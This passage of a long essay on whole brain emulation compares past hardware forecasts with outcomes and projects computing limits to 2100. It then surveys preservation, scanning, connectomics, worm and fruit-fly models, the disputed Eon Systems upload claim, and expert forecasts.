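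He was less accurate about Blue Gene, a machine that IBM had already announced. In 2000 he reported that it would perform over 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second by around 2005. The fastest version in 2005 reached about a quarter of that speed, and no machine on the TOP500 list reached 10<sup>15</sup> until 2008.

Moravec changed his forecast several times as he revised his estimate of the brain's power. In 1974, when his estimate was 10<sup>12</sup>, he thought a project on the scale of the Apollo program could reach that speed in about ten years by connecting a million microprocessors, but nobody tried. By the end of the 1970s he expected a supercomputer to reach the same speed in about 20 years, and one did in 1997.

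His later forecasts were about price, which is harder to check because it depends on what counts as a computer. In the mid-1980s he predicted that $10,000 would buy 10<sup>13</sup> operations per second by 2020 or 2030. At HumanProgress's price for late 2017, that much computing already cost about $300. In 1998 he predicted that $1,000 would buy 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second in the 2020s, which would have cost $3,000 at the 2017 price. Nvidia's RTX 5080 graphics card, launched in January 2025 at $999, is specified at about 5.6 × 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s at 32 bits and between 1 and 2 × 10<sup>14</sup> at 16 bits. A buyer still needs the rest of the computer, but $1,000 in 1998 was worth nearly $2,000 in 2025, so I would count this forecast as a success at 16 bits.

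Kurzweil's price forecasts failed. In Forbes' *Long Live AI* (2005), he said that $1,000 would buy 10<sup>16</sup> calculations per second by around 2020, enough for "strong" (general) AI. The largest machines passed that speed well before 2020, the first being Japan's K computer in 2011. But 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s would have cost about $1 million at the V100's price in 2020, and about $350,000 at Colossus's prices in 2025. Graphics cards for gamers are cheaper, but a $999 card is 50 to 100 times too slow at 16 bits. If operations per dollar keep growing 1.3 times a year, $1,000 will buy 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s in about 2040, some 20 years later than he forecast.

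| Forecast | Operations per second | Price or machine | Date forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, late 1970s | 10<sup>12</sup> | Supercomputer | About 2000 | Reached in 1997 |
| Moravec, mid-1980s | 10<sup>13</sup> | $10,000 | 2020 or 2030 | About $300 by late 2017 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10<sup>14</sup> | Supercomputer | About 2008 | Reached by 2005 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10<sup>14</sup> | $1,000 | 2020s | Reached by 2025 at 16 bits |
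| Bostrom, 1998 | 10<sup>14</sup> | Supercomputer | 2004–2008 | Reached by 2005 |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 10<sup>17</sup> | Supercomputer | 2015–2024 | Reached in 2018 |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> | $4,000 | 2019 | About $600,000 in late 2017 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10<sup>16</sup> | $1,000 | About 2020 | About $1 million in 2020 |

The slowdown in the decline of prices explains only part of Kurzweil's error. At $640 per gigaflop, 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s cost $6.4 billion in 2000. To fall to $1,000 by 2020, the price had to halve every 10 or 11 months. Even if it had kept falling tenfold every four years, as it had in the 1980s and 1990s, the price in 2020 would still have been $64,000. Moravec predicted a $1,000 brain-equivalent computer for roughly the same date as Kurzweil, but he assumed it would need only a hundredth of the speed.

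In a list of dates published by Computerwoche, Kurzweil also predicted that by 2030, $1,000 would buy a computer 1,000 times as powerful as a brain. He estimates that a brain performs 10<sup>16</sup> calculations per second, so this computer would perform 10<sup>19</sup>, at least 50,000 times as many as the $999 card performs at 16 bits.

Moravec was also wrong to expect that nobody would use a $20 million supercomputer for AI. The owner of Colossus built it for AI, and it cost about 350 times as much. Moravec had pictured one computer for each artificial worker, but a company can train a model once on a huge machine and then run many copies of it. His 1998 paper describes almost exactly this arrangement for robots, in which big computers at the factory do the learning and cheap ones use the results. The $1,000 computer is therefore a less important milestone than he or Kurzweil supposed.

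## How much further hardware could grow by 2100

The formula behind the classic forecasts also works with a yearly growth factor, g, in place of a doubling time. If the best machine now performs A operations per second, its successors will reach the R that a brain model needs after

ln(R/A) / ln(g) years,

where ln is the natural logarithm. If speed doubles every five years, g is about 1.149. LineShine performs 2.2 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s, so its successors would reach 10<sup>22</sup> after ln(4,545)/ln(1.149), or 61 years, which is 2087.

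The table does this for five of Sandberg and Bostrom's levels of detail. The first date in each pair starts from LineShine's 64-bit speed, and the second starts from Colossus 2's 16-bit speed of 1.1 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s.

| FLOP/s needed | What the model represents | No further progress | Doubling every five years | Doubling every two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>18</sup> | Neurons and spikes | Already reached | Already reached | Already reached |
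| 10<sup>22</sup> | Parts of neurons | Never | 2087 or 2042 | 2050 or 2032 |
| 10<sup>25</sup> | Small molecules | Never | 2137 or 2092 | 2070 or 2052 |
| 10<sup>30</sup> | Protein complexes in their places | Never | 2220 or 2175 | 2103 or 2086 |
| 10<sup>43</sup> | Single molecules | Never | 2436 or 2391 | 2190 or 2172 |

Between 2026 and 2100, hardware capacity would grow by a factor of about 10<sup>11</sup> if it doubled every two years, but only about 29,000 if it doubled every five. The choice of starting machine changes the result by nine doublings. Models of neurons can probably use low-precision numbers, but chemical simulations usually need at least 32 bits, so for requirements of 10<sup>25</sup> and above, the date may fall between the two given.

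"Never" assumes that nobody builds a bigger machine with today's technology. Somebody could build one capable of 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP/s, which would cost $350 billion at Colossus's prices. But 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP/s would cost $350 trillion, about three times the world's annual economic output.

General AI may not need any of this growth, since Colossus 2 already meets Carlsmith's higher estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain's performance. Growth matters mainly for emulating a brain in finer detail and for making the computing cheap.

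### What physics leaves for ordinary chips

Chipmakers have gained much of their speed by shrinking transistors, and they can't make one smaller than an atom. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* models what happens when shrinking stops. It fits the speeds of 1,948 graphics chips released between 2006 and 2021 to two variables, transistor size and the number of cores (processing units that work in parallel). It assumes that transistors can't shrink below about 0.7 nanometers and that each core needs some minimum number of transistors. In the median projection, transistors stop shrinking around 2030 and the number of cores stops growing around 2033. The best chips would then perform 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s at 32 bits, 2 to 18 times as fast as the $999 graphics card of 2025.

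Epoch AI's model measures transistor size by the names of manufacturing processes, which have become misleading. In a "3-nanometer" process, neighboring transistor gates are 48 nanometers apart, and the industry's roadmap projects that this distance will fall only to 38 nanometers by 2037. If the other dimensions shrink in proportion, density will rise by about 60 percent. The model also leaves out stacked chips and the special circuits that make AI chips fast at low precision, so it is more useful for estimating when shrinking will end than how fast chips will eventually be.

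Heat may be the tighter limit. A chip's speed is its power multiplied by its operations per joule, and designers can't keep adding power to a piece of silicon the size of a postage stamp. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how many operations per joule present technology could ever reach. (CMOS is the type of transistor circuit in nearly all current chips.) They divided the energy of one operation between transistors and wires:

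E = Q × N + C × L × N × V<sup>2</sup>.

Q is the energy lost when one transistor switches, and N is the number of transistors that switch, each of which charges one wire. C is the wire's capacitance per meter, L is its length, and V is the voltage.

Ho and colleagues put Q between 3 × 10<sup>-20</sup> and 10<sup>-18</sup> joules. Even the low figure is ten times Landauer's minimum, because heat would flip a transistor at random if it stored only the minimum energy. They put N between 30 and 3,000. A bare circuit for multiplying two 4-bit numbers has about 300 transistors, of which roughly a tenth switch at any moment, but a working chip also needs control circuits. The capacitance of wires has hardly changed in 15 years. Voltage is now about 0.7 volts and might fall to 0.1 at the lowest.

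At the middle of each range, transistors and wires each use about 5 × 10<sup>-17</sup> joules. Ho and colleagues drew values at random from the ranges and got a typical limit of 4.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> 4-bit operations per joule. The energy of a multiplication grows roughly with the square of the number's length, so the limit for 16-bit operations is a sixteenth of that, or 2.9 × 10<sup>14</sup>. An H100 performs 1.4 × 10<sup>12</sup> per joule, which leaves room for a 207-fold improvement. The uncertainty is about a factor of five either way.

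A 207-fold improvement is fewer than eight doublings. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the efficiency of AI hardware improves by roughly 40 percent a year. At that rate, the H100's successors would reach the limit in about 2038. If efficiency instead doubled every five years, they would reach it around 2060.

A brain simulation would probably never get close to this limit. Ho and colleagues count only the short wires inside an arithmetic unit to make the limit as generous as possible. By their figures, a 16-bit operation takes about 0.15 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while reading one bit from a chip's main memory takes about 5 picojoules. Fetching a 16-bit number therefore uses more than 500 times as much energy as doing arithmetic on it, and a simulated synapse needs a fetch for every operation or two.

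### The power needed for 10<sup>25</sup> and 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP/s

Landauer's principle allows far more operations per joule than present technology achieves. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), which calls itself a rough research note, assumes that an 8-bit operation erases about ten bits, slightly more than the minimum of eight. At room temperature, a joule is enough to erase at most 3 × 10<sup>20</sup> bits, so the limit is 3 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations per joule. The ten-bit assumption is optimistic, since existing multiplier designs erase at least 512 bits. The table includes both figures.

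| Technology | Operations per joule | Power for 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP/s | Power for 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 1.4 × 10<sup>12</sup> | 7 terawatts | 700,000 terawatts |
| Limit of present technology, 16-bit | 2.9 × 10<sup>14</sup> | 34 gigawatts | 3,400 terawatts |
| Landauer's limit, 512 erasures per 8-bit operation | 6 × 10<sup>17</sup> | 17 megawatts | 1.7 terawatts |
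| Landauer's limit, 10 erasures per 8-bit operation | 3 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 0.3 megawatts | 33 gigawatts |

The world uses about 3.5 terawatts of electricity on average, and Forethought estimates that data centers use 1 to 1.5 percent of it. A machine with 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP/s is therefore out of reach at today's efficiency. At the efficiency limit of present technology, it would use about as much electricity as the world's data centers do now, which would make it an enormous but possible project.

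Reaching 10<sup>30</sup> on Earth would take a technology that works much closer to Landauer's limit than today's does. At the H100's efficiency, the machine would need four times the sunlight that strikes the Earth. At the limit of present technology, it would still need about a thousand times the world's electricity. Its waste heat would then come to nearly 7 watts per square meter of the planet's surface, enough to warm the climate more than doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would.

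Simulating individual molecules, at 10<sup>43</sup> FLOP/s, would take about a thousandth of the Sun's power output even with only ten erasures per operation. It would also run too slowly. To keep up with a real brain, the computer would have to finish each one-femtosecond step in a femtosecond, but a transistor takes about 100 picoseconds to switch once, which is 100,000 times too long. Adding processors wouldn't help, because each step depends on the one before.

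### Ways past the limits

Stacking chips shortens the wires between memory and processor. Manufacturers already stack memory on a large scale. Flash memory has more than 200 layers of cells, and the fast memory in AI chips is a stack of about a dozen thin chips. Processors are harder to stack because they produce much more heat, and the ones in the middle have no exposed surface to lose it through. Stacking reduces the energy needed to move data but not the energy needed to switch a transistor.

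Optical links carry data as light, so the energy per bit barely rises with distance. Data centers already use optical fiber between racks, and in 2025 Nvidia announced network switches with the optical parts beside the switching chip. The next step is to bring optical links to the processor. Arithmetic would still be electronic, and each conversion between electricity and light uses energy, so ordinary wires remain better over very short distances.

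Superconducting logic replaces transistors with switches that have no electrical resistance when very cold. One switching event takes about 10<sup>-19</sup> joules, compared with at least 10<sup>-16</sup> for a logic gate in a current chip. But the circuits work at about 4 degrees above absolute zero (4 kelvin), and a refrigerator uses hundreds of watts to remove one watt of heat at that temperature. Cooling doesn't get around Landauer's limit, because although the minimum energy to erase a bit is 75 times lower at 4 kelvin than at room temperature, even a perfect refrigerator would use as much energy as the lower temperature saves. In 2020 researchers at Yokohama National University built a 4-bit superconducting processor with about 20,000 switches, while an H100 has 80 billion transistors. Nobody has yet made superconducting memory nearly as dense as conventional memory.

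Only reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits, could in principle beat Landauer's limit. A reversible circuit recovers the energy stored in its wires instead of turning it into heat, and to do this it has to charge the wires slowly. If a wire has resistance R and capacitance C, charging it to voltage V over a time t wastes roughly

(RC/t) × C × V<sup>2</sup>.

A reversible circuit that runs a hundred times slower wastes a hundredth of the energy per operation, but doing the same work then takes a hundred times as many circuits. At present, the extra chips would cost more than the electricity they save. Ho and colleagues calculate that an H100, which sold for $30,000 in 2023, uses only about $3,000 of electricity in five years. Reversible chips will make economic sense when chips are cheap and electricity is the main cost.

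Evidence that reversible computers work still comes only from prototypes. Researchers at MIT built small reversible processors in the 1990s, and Vaire Computing, a start-up, reported in 2025 that a test chip had recovered part of the energy in its circuits. Even ordinary erasing is slow near Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. Physicists in Lyon confirmed Landauer's principle in 2012 by erasing a bit stored in the position of a tiny glass bead, but they came close to the minimum only when each erasure took tens of seconds. Nobody has built a fast computer of any kind that works near this limit, and it would be rash either to count on one by 2100 or to rule it out.

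### Electricity, memory and money

So far, the largest machines have grown mostly because their owners bought more chips and power, and that growth has to slow well before hardware reaches its physical limits. Epoch AI finds that the record for a single data center's power has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024. It is now about one gigawatt. If the trend continued, by about 2036 one site would use as much electricity as the whole world does today.

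Growth in spending reaches its limit nearly as soon. At Colossus's prices, the hardware in Colossus 2 would cost about $38 billion. If the cost of the leading machine keeps growing 1.9 times a year, it will equal the world's present annual output by about 2039. Both trends must end, and after that the largest machine can grow only as fast as the economy, the technology and people's willingness to pay allow.

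Supply already limits hardware growth in the short run. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a March 2026 finding that high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging (the step that joins processors to their memory) limited AI chip production in 2025 more than the supply of processors did. Factories can expand, so this is weak evidence about 2100, but memory shortages are a particular problem for brain simulation, which needs memory more than arithmetic. Politics can also slow construction. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, wrote in November 2026 that American construction for 2027 was largely settled, but that a prolonged freeze on permits in Texas had become the biggest single risk to the data centers planned for 2028.

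The price of electricity also limits how far the price of computing can fall. An H100 and five years of electricity to run it now cost $33,000. If the chip were free and reached the limit of efficiency, the same computing would cost about $15. That is a 2,200-fold reduction, or eleven doublings of computing per dollar. At one doubling every two years, computing would reach that price by about 2050. The rest of the 37 doublings would have to come from cheaper electricity, larger budgets or a different technology.

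### Whether progress is nearly over

Dettmers, who put the brain at 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s in 2015, thinks even these eleven doublings are unrealistic. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025), he argues that graphics chips reached their best performance per cost around 2018. Since then, he says, designers have relied on improvements that work only once, such as special circuits for neural networks and faster stacked memory. They also shortened numbers from 32 bits to 16, then 8, then 4, which leaves little room to go further. He expects the remaining gains, from better ways of connecting racks of chips, to run out in 2026 or 2027.

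Dettmers's physical argument is that smaller transistors make arithmetic more efficient, but data still has to travel from memory to where the arithmetic happens, and a larger memory is on average further away. For example, a processor's large caches are slower than its small ones, even though both use the same technology. He thinks engineers could easily put 10 exaflops on a single chip, but couldn't supply it with data.

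The claim about 2018 is too strong. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300 has roughly 200 times the performance of the 2016 P100 at about 5.5 times the price, after inflation, so it is about 37 times as cost-effective. Some of that gain came before 2018, and some came from the one-off improvements on Dettmers's list. A fairer test compares chips that both have the special circuits, at the same precision. The V100 cost about $10,000 in 2020 and the H100 $30,000 in 2023. The H100 does 2.7 times as many 16-bit operations per dollar.

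He is close to right about memory, though. Nvidia's specifications list a memory bandwidth of 0.9 terabytes per second for the V100 and 3.35 for the H100, so bandwidth per dollar rose by only about a quarter. This figure matters more for simulating a brain than the other one.

Dan Fu, a computer scientist at the computing company Together AI, replied to Dettmers a week later. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarizes his case. Training runs often use only about 20 percent of their chips' rated speed, and running a finished model often uses less than 10 percent, so better software could get much more out of existing chips. Fu stressed this unused performance again when he and Dettmers appeared on the MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026). He may well be right about the next few years. But going from 20 percent to 100 would be a fivefold gain that a program can make only once,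 and it is the same kind of improvement that Dettmers says is running out.

A better reply to Dettmers is that his evidence covers only a few years of graphics chips, while the forecast covers 74 years. Seventy-four years ago, in 1952, computers ran on vacuum tubes. Prices can also fall after a technology stops improving, as factories recover their costs and competitors cut margins, and Epoch AI notes that Nvidia's margins are relatively high. Neither point guarantees further gains. Computers were nowhere near a physical limit when transistors replaced tubes, but the energy efficiency of a successor to present chips could improve by at most six or seven factors of ten before reaching Landauer's limit, unless the successor were reversible. Dettmers gives good reasons to doubt two-year doublings for the rest of the century, but weak reasons to expect no progress at all.

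### What could run by 2100

The next table gives the finest level of detail that the largest machine could simulate in real time in 2100, at its rated speed.

| Case | Largest machine, from Colossus 2 (16-bit) | Finest level | Finest level, starting from LineShine (64-bit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further progress | 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s | Neurons and spikes | Neurons and spikes |
| Doubling every five years | 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Small molecules | Parts of neurons |
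| Doubling every two years | 1.5 × 10<sup>32</sup> | Protein complexes in their places | States of protein complexes |

The five-year case needs no new physics. At the energy-efficiency limit that Ho and colleagues estimate, a machine with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP/s would draw about 110 gigawatts, or 3 percent of the world's present electricity. The two-year case's machine would need three times the sunlight that reaches the Earth if it used ordinary chips, and about 5 terawatts if it worked at Landauer's limit with ten erasures per operation. Reaching 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP/s by 2100 would therefore depend on a technology that exists today only as small prototypes.

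Rated speed overstates what the machines in all three cases would deliver in a simulation. The 2025 mouse cortex simulation used about 2 percent of Fugaku's rated speed. At 2 percent, the machine in the five-year case would deliver 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP/s, which is enough to simulate the parts of neurons but not their small molecules. If hardware made no further progress, Colossus 2 would still deliver 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s at the same 2 percent, enough to simulate neurons and their spikes. Simulating at that level needs 8,000 terabytes of memory, and Colossus 2 has about 88,000 if each of its H100-equivalents comes with an H100's 80 gigabytes.

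Most of the experts at Sandberg and Bostrom's workshop thought an emulation would need a level of detail somewhere between spiking neurons and small molecules. Existing hardware can simulate the least detailed end of that range, and slow growth would be enough for the middle. If small molecules matter, the machine in the five-year case could simulate them while running at 2 percent of its rated speed, but it would take about 17 seconds to simulate one second of brain activity.

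## What a brain emulation needs besides hardware

To emulate a brain, a computer needs a model of the brain as well as enough speed and memory. Building and testing that model takes six steps.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve | A brain, at or near death | Tissue with its structure fixed in place |
| Scan | Preserved tissue | Images detailed enough to show single synapses |
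| Trace | Images | A connectome, which is a map of which neurons connect to which |
| Infer behavior | The connectome, and recordings from living brains | Equations and numbers for every neuron and synapse |
| Connect a body | The equations | A running model that senses and acts in some environment |
| Check | The activity and behavior of the model and of the animal | A measure of how well they agree |

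The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is the best test of whether the steps work. It has only 302 neurons, and biologists published its wiring in 1986. Hardware is no obstacle. *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (Schons, 2025) reports that a modern laptop can comfortably run even a model the size of an insect's brain. But nobody has built a model that behaves like the worm across a wide range of conditions.

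### Preserving and scanning

The most relevant preservation method is aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation, which fixes the brain with chemicals and then stores it at a very low temperature. It preserves the wiring and probably the positions of proteins and other large molecules, but it stops all electrical activity and lets the differences in charge and concentration across cell membranes run down.

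This loss may not matter for long-term memories. Surgeons sometimes cool a patient until the brain's electrical activity stops, and the patient's old memories survive. But nobody has read a memory out of a preserved brain, and neuroscientists disagree about whether it is possible. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) asked them how likely it is that a perfectly preserved brain retains enough information to decode at least some long-term memories. The median answer was 41 percent, but the answers clustered around 10 percent and 75 percent. For a full emulation that reproduces an animal's memories, the median was 40 percent if researchers had only the preserved brain and recordings from other members of the species, and 62 percent if they had also recorded from that animal's own cells while it was alive.

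To scan the tissue, technicians cut it into slices tens of nanometers thick and photograph each one with an electron microscope. This destroys the brain, so nobody can go back for information the scan missed. At a resolution of 10 nanometers, the images take up 4 to 12 terabytes for a worm, about a million for a mouse brain, and 2 to 2.8 billion for a human brain. The best compression methods shrink such data up to 128-fold, which would still leave roughly 20 million terabytes for a human brain.

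Electron microscopes show the shapes of cells but very little of their chemistry. The images don't show which receptors a synapse has or which ion channels are in a membrane, and these determine how strong the synapse is and how easily the neuron fires. Expansion microscopy may solve this. It swells the tissue until light microscopes can make out synapses, and colored labels mark particular proteins. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the method has reached a resolution of about 20 nanometers in mouse cortex, but as of 2025 nobody had used it to produce a connectome with molecular labels. In the worm, a tough outer skin keeps many labels out.

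### Tracing the wiring

The team that mapped the worm's neurons found their computer, which had 64 kilobytes of memory, inadequate, so they traced the neurons on printed images with colored pens. The project took 15 years. The map shows about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 electrical ones, but it combines images from five animals of different ages and sexes, so it doesn't describe any one worm. Later teams have mapped about ten individual worms and found that even genetically identical ones differ in some of their synapses.

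Today, programs trace each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct the places where a program has split one neuron or merged two. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the whole process, from preparing the sample to checking the result, cost $16,500 per neuron for the original worm map (in 2025 dollars) and costs about $100 per neuron in recent work on zebrafish larvae. For mice, Schons estimates a cost of more than $1,000 per neuron, because mammalian neurons are larger and more intricate.

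At $1,000 per neuron, a human connectome would cost $86 trillion, roughly three-quarters of the world's annual output. The cost fell from $16,500 to $100 per neuron in about 39 years, halving about every five years. If the cost for mammals fell at that rate until 2100, a human connectome would cost about $5 billion, which a large government program could afford. This is only an illustration, since the trend comes from a handful of projects on different species.

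The largest piece of human brain that anyone has scanned at this resolution is about a cubic millimeter, less than a millionth of the whole. It contains about 16,000 neurons, and people have fully checked the tracing of only 104 of them. The largest such piece of mouse brain is also a cubic millimeter and has about 120,000 neurons.

### Why the worm's wiring was not enough

A connectome does not show what each neuron does with its inputs. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, combined the worm's wiring with models of its ion channels, muscles and body. Biologists had measured only a few of the worm's ion channels directly, so the project had to use values from similar channels in other animals.

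In 2023, Randi and colleagues tested how well the wiring predicts the flow of signals. They used light to activate single neurons in the worm's head and watched which others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often took routes that the wiring didn't predict, because neurons also release molecules called neuropeptides, which reach cells they have no synapse with. The worm's genes encode more than 300 neuropeptides, and some act within seconds, so a model that omits them will get even brief responses wrong.

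Researchers can try to fill in the missing numbers by recording from living animals. The usual technique is calcium imaging, which uses a protein that glows more brightly when a neuron is active. For one of the largest worm datasets, Atanas and colleagues recorded about 60 freely moving worms for 16 minutes each. They measured about 150 neurons per worm, half the total, 1.7 times a second.

The best recordings of brain activity cover about 80 percent of a larval zebrafish's neurons, 2 percent of a mouse's, 1 percent of a fruit fly's and almost none of a human's. Zanichelli and colleagues define whole-brain recording as capturing more than 90 percent of the neurons at once, and no method has done that in enough detail to detect every spike. Schons thinks it may not happen for mice until late this century, if at all.

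More recordings alone would not be enough, because many different sets of numbers can produce the same activity. To tell them apart, researchers need experiments like Randi's, in which they change something and observe the effect. Neither kind of measurement is possible in a human brain on the necessary scale. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore propose to learn from small animals how a neuron's structure and molecules determine its behavior, and then apply those rules to larger brains that researchers have only scanned. This approach can produce a human emulation only if the rules carry over from one species to another.

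The last step before checking is to give the model a body. OpenWorm's simulated worm can crawl, but signals travel only from its neurons to its muscles, so it can't feel what it touches. BAAIWorm, which Chinese researchers published in 2024, also sends sensory signals back to the neurons, and its worm moves in a realistic zigzag. A real worm also follows chemical trails, seeks out its preferred temperature, sleeps, and learns to avoid smells it associates with harm. Schons calls the behavior of both models "limited and often inaccurate".

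The failure to emulate such a simple animal in 40 years is weaker evidence against the feasibility of emulation than it seems, because for most of that time nobody could take the necessary measurements. Biologists first used light to control worm neurons in 2005. Few people have tried to emulate any animal, either. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and probably no more than 5,000 including related work in neuroscience, hardware and software.

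Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* argues that the tools finally exist. The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* (2026), an essay by the MIT neuroscientist Ed Boyden, claims that researchers can already map, stimulate and record at the scale of the worm's entire nervous system. Both may be right, but as of 2025 nobody had used the tools to record 90 percent of a worm's neurons. If somebody collects that data and the models still fail, the worm will be much stronger evidence against emulation.

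### The fruit fly

The adult fruit fly has several hundred times as many neurons as the worm, but models of its brain have in some ways done better. In 2024, researchers published the connectome of a whole adult fly brain, and Shiu and colleagues used the data to model more than 127,000 neurons. They used simple integrate-and-fire neurons and inferred from other evidence which synapses excite and which inhibit. The model correctly predicted how several circuits for feeding and grooming work in real flies.

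This is the best evidence so far that wiring and simple neurons can explain some behavior. One reason for the difference may be that integrate-and-fire models describe neurons that spike, while most worm neurons seem to use smoothly varying voltages instead. But feeding and grooming are fairly fixed responses. The model doesn't learn, and it has no hormones or hunger, so it would respond to sugar in the same way after a large meal as after a day without food. (Philip Shiu is also an author of the report by Zanichelli and colleagues, so that report is not a fully independent judge of his model.)

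### The claim of an uploaded fly

In early March 2026, a cofounder of Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, posted a video of a virtual fly that walked, looked for food and groomed itself. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the company said a model with more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses was controlling the fly's body. Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, says Eon's chief executive then appeared to confirm that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. The posts drew millions of views.

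Eon Systems' own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. It calls the fly "still very much a work-in-progress" and credits the connectome and the brain models to other researchers. *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* describes the result as a combination of existing models of the fly's brain and body. It also points out that the system seemed to have no model of the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. In a real fly, that part turns the brain's commands into leg movements, so something else must have done this in the simulation.

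Virtual fly bodies can already move realistically without a model of a fly's brain. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes one that walks and flies under the control of an artificial network trained to copy the movements of real flies. Another, NeuroMechFly v2 from the Swiss university EPFL, can see, smell and cross rough ground. So a video of a virtual fly walking to its food doesn't show how much of the behavior comes from the brain model.

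Two weeks after Eon's announcement, Brunton, Abe and colleagues made the same point with an experiment, *The digital sphinx*. They connected a network based on a worm's connectome to the virtual body of a fly and trained it by reinforcement learning, which rewards a program for getting closer to a goal. The network learned to move the fly's body convincingly, although worms have no legs. One reviewer took the paper's main purpose to be refuting Eon. The experiment shows that lifelike movement doesn't prove a brain model correct, but not that Eon's fly worked in the same way. The Decoder contrasts Eon's approach with earlier projects that relied on reinforcement learning.

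Some of Eon's own advisers objected as well. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* quotes Kenneth Hayworth, president of the Brain Preservation Foundation, who says he had told the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence. Eon has shown that it can connect a brain model to a body and run the two together, which is useful engineering. But it has not published evidence that the model reproduces what happens inside a fly, and without that evidence there is no reason to call the model an emulation.

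### What a real test would involve

Researchers can test whether a brain model predicts neural activity that they didn't use to fit it, the animal's response when they switch particular neurons on or off, and the animal's behavior in new situations. A model that passed all three tests would be hard to dismiss as an imitation. Researchers have no agreed standard for any of these tests, but they have started to build some. ZAPBench, a benchmark published in 2025, scores models on how well they predict the future activity of more than 70,000 neurons in a larval zebrafish.

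Zanichelli and colleagues argue that a model should not be called an emulation, however well it performs, unless it has certain features, including an accurate connectome, many cell types, neurons with several compartments, connections that grow and disappear, and interacting chemical signals. They rated existing models on ten such features, and none scored highly on all of them.

Memory would be a demanding test of whether a scan contains enough information. The Brain Inspired podcast episode *BI 227 Decoding Memories* describes a $100,000 prize for anyone who can read a single nontrivial memory, such as an animal's learned route through a maze, from a static map of synapses.

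A model can also predict a brain's activity well without being an emulation. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to collect about 14,000 hours of brain scans from roughly 100 people and train an AI model on them. Each measurement in these scans combines the activity of a great many neurons, so the "digital twin" could predict a person's scans perfectly and still contain nothing that corresponds to a particular neuron or synapse.

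### Forecasts

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, estimated a 50 percent chance that whole brain emulation, if it is ever achieved, will arrive before 2064.

Sandberg's model has a simple structure. Emulation becomes possible when the last of its requirements is ready:

T = max(T<sub>hardware</sub>, T<sub>scanning</sub>, T<sub>neuroscience</sub>).

He drew each date at random from a range he thought reasonable, and repeated this 100,000 times. For hardware, each run used a level of detail, a budget between $1 million and $1 billion, and a curve for the future price of computing. In the simulation, serious work on scanning began at some point in the 30 years after 2014 and took about ten years on average. Work on turning scans into working models began at the same time, but its length varied much more.

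His results depend heavily on the hardware curve. His main version fits past data with a curve that eventually levels off. In *Computing Cost Floor Soon*, a response to an earlier version, Robin Hanson objected that this curve has computing costs reaching a permanent floor by about 2040. An appendix to the later version uses an exponential curve with no floor. Surprisingly, this moves the forecast for emulation half a century later, because the exponential follows the slower average growth over the whole historical record.

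| Hardware curve | Runs that never succeed | 25% of successes by | 50% by | 75% by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels off, main data | 20% | 2053 | 2064 | 2080 |
| Levels off, Nordhaus's data | 51% | 2047 | 2059 | 2074 |
| Exponential | None, in principle | 2101 | 2115 | 2129 |

In the main version, 80 percent of runs succeed and half of those do so by 2064, so the chance of emulation by then is 40 percent, counting the runs that fail. By 2080 it is 60 percent. With the exponential curve, the chance by 2100 is less than 25 percent. Every version also assumes that researchers can work out how to turn a scan into a model, and Sandberg says nobody can estimate the probability of that. He calls the inputs his own guesses and advises readers to take the predictions with "a great deal of salt".

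Hardware was the last requirement to be met in 56 percent of his main runs, neuroscience in 35 percent and scanning in 8 percent. Hardware now looks like less of a problem than this suggests, since he allowed at most one billion dollars for a machine and companies already spend tens of billions on one. That makes the date depend more on neuroscience, which he considered the hardest part to estimate.

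The survey by Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues provides a more recent forecast. Between August and October 2024, they invited researchers who had published on the physical basis of memory and people listed in the abstracts of a computational neuroscience conference. They received 33 responses from the first group (12 percent) and 279 from the second (7 percent). The questions about emulation came near the end of the questionnaire, which about 230 people finished.

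The survey counted a digital brain as a whole brain emulation only if its behavior would be indistinguishable from the original's. For worms, mice and humans, respondents gave the years by which they were 10, 50 and 90 percent confident that at least one such emulation would have existed. The table shows the median answers.

| Species | 10% confident | 50% confident | 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
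| *C. elegans* | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

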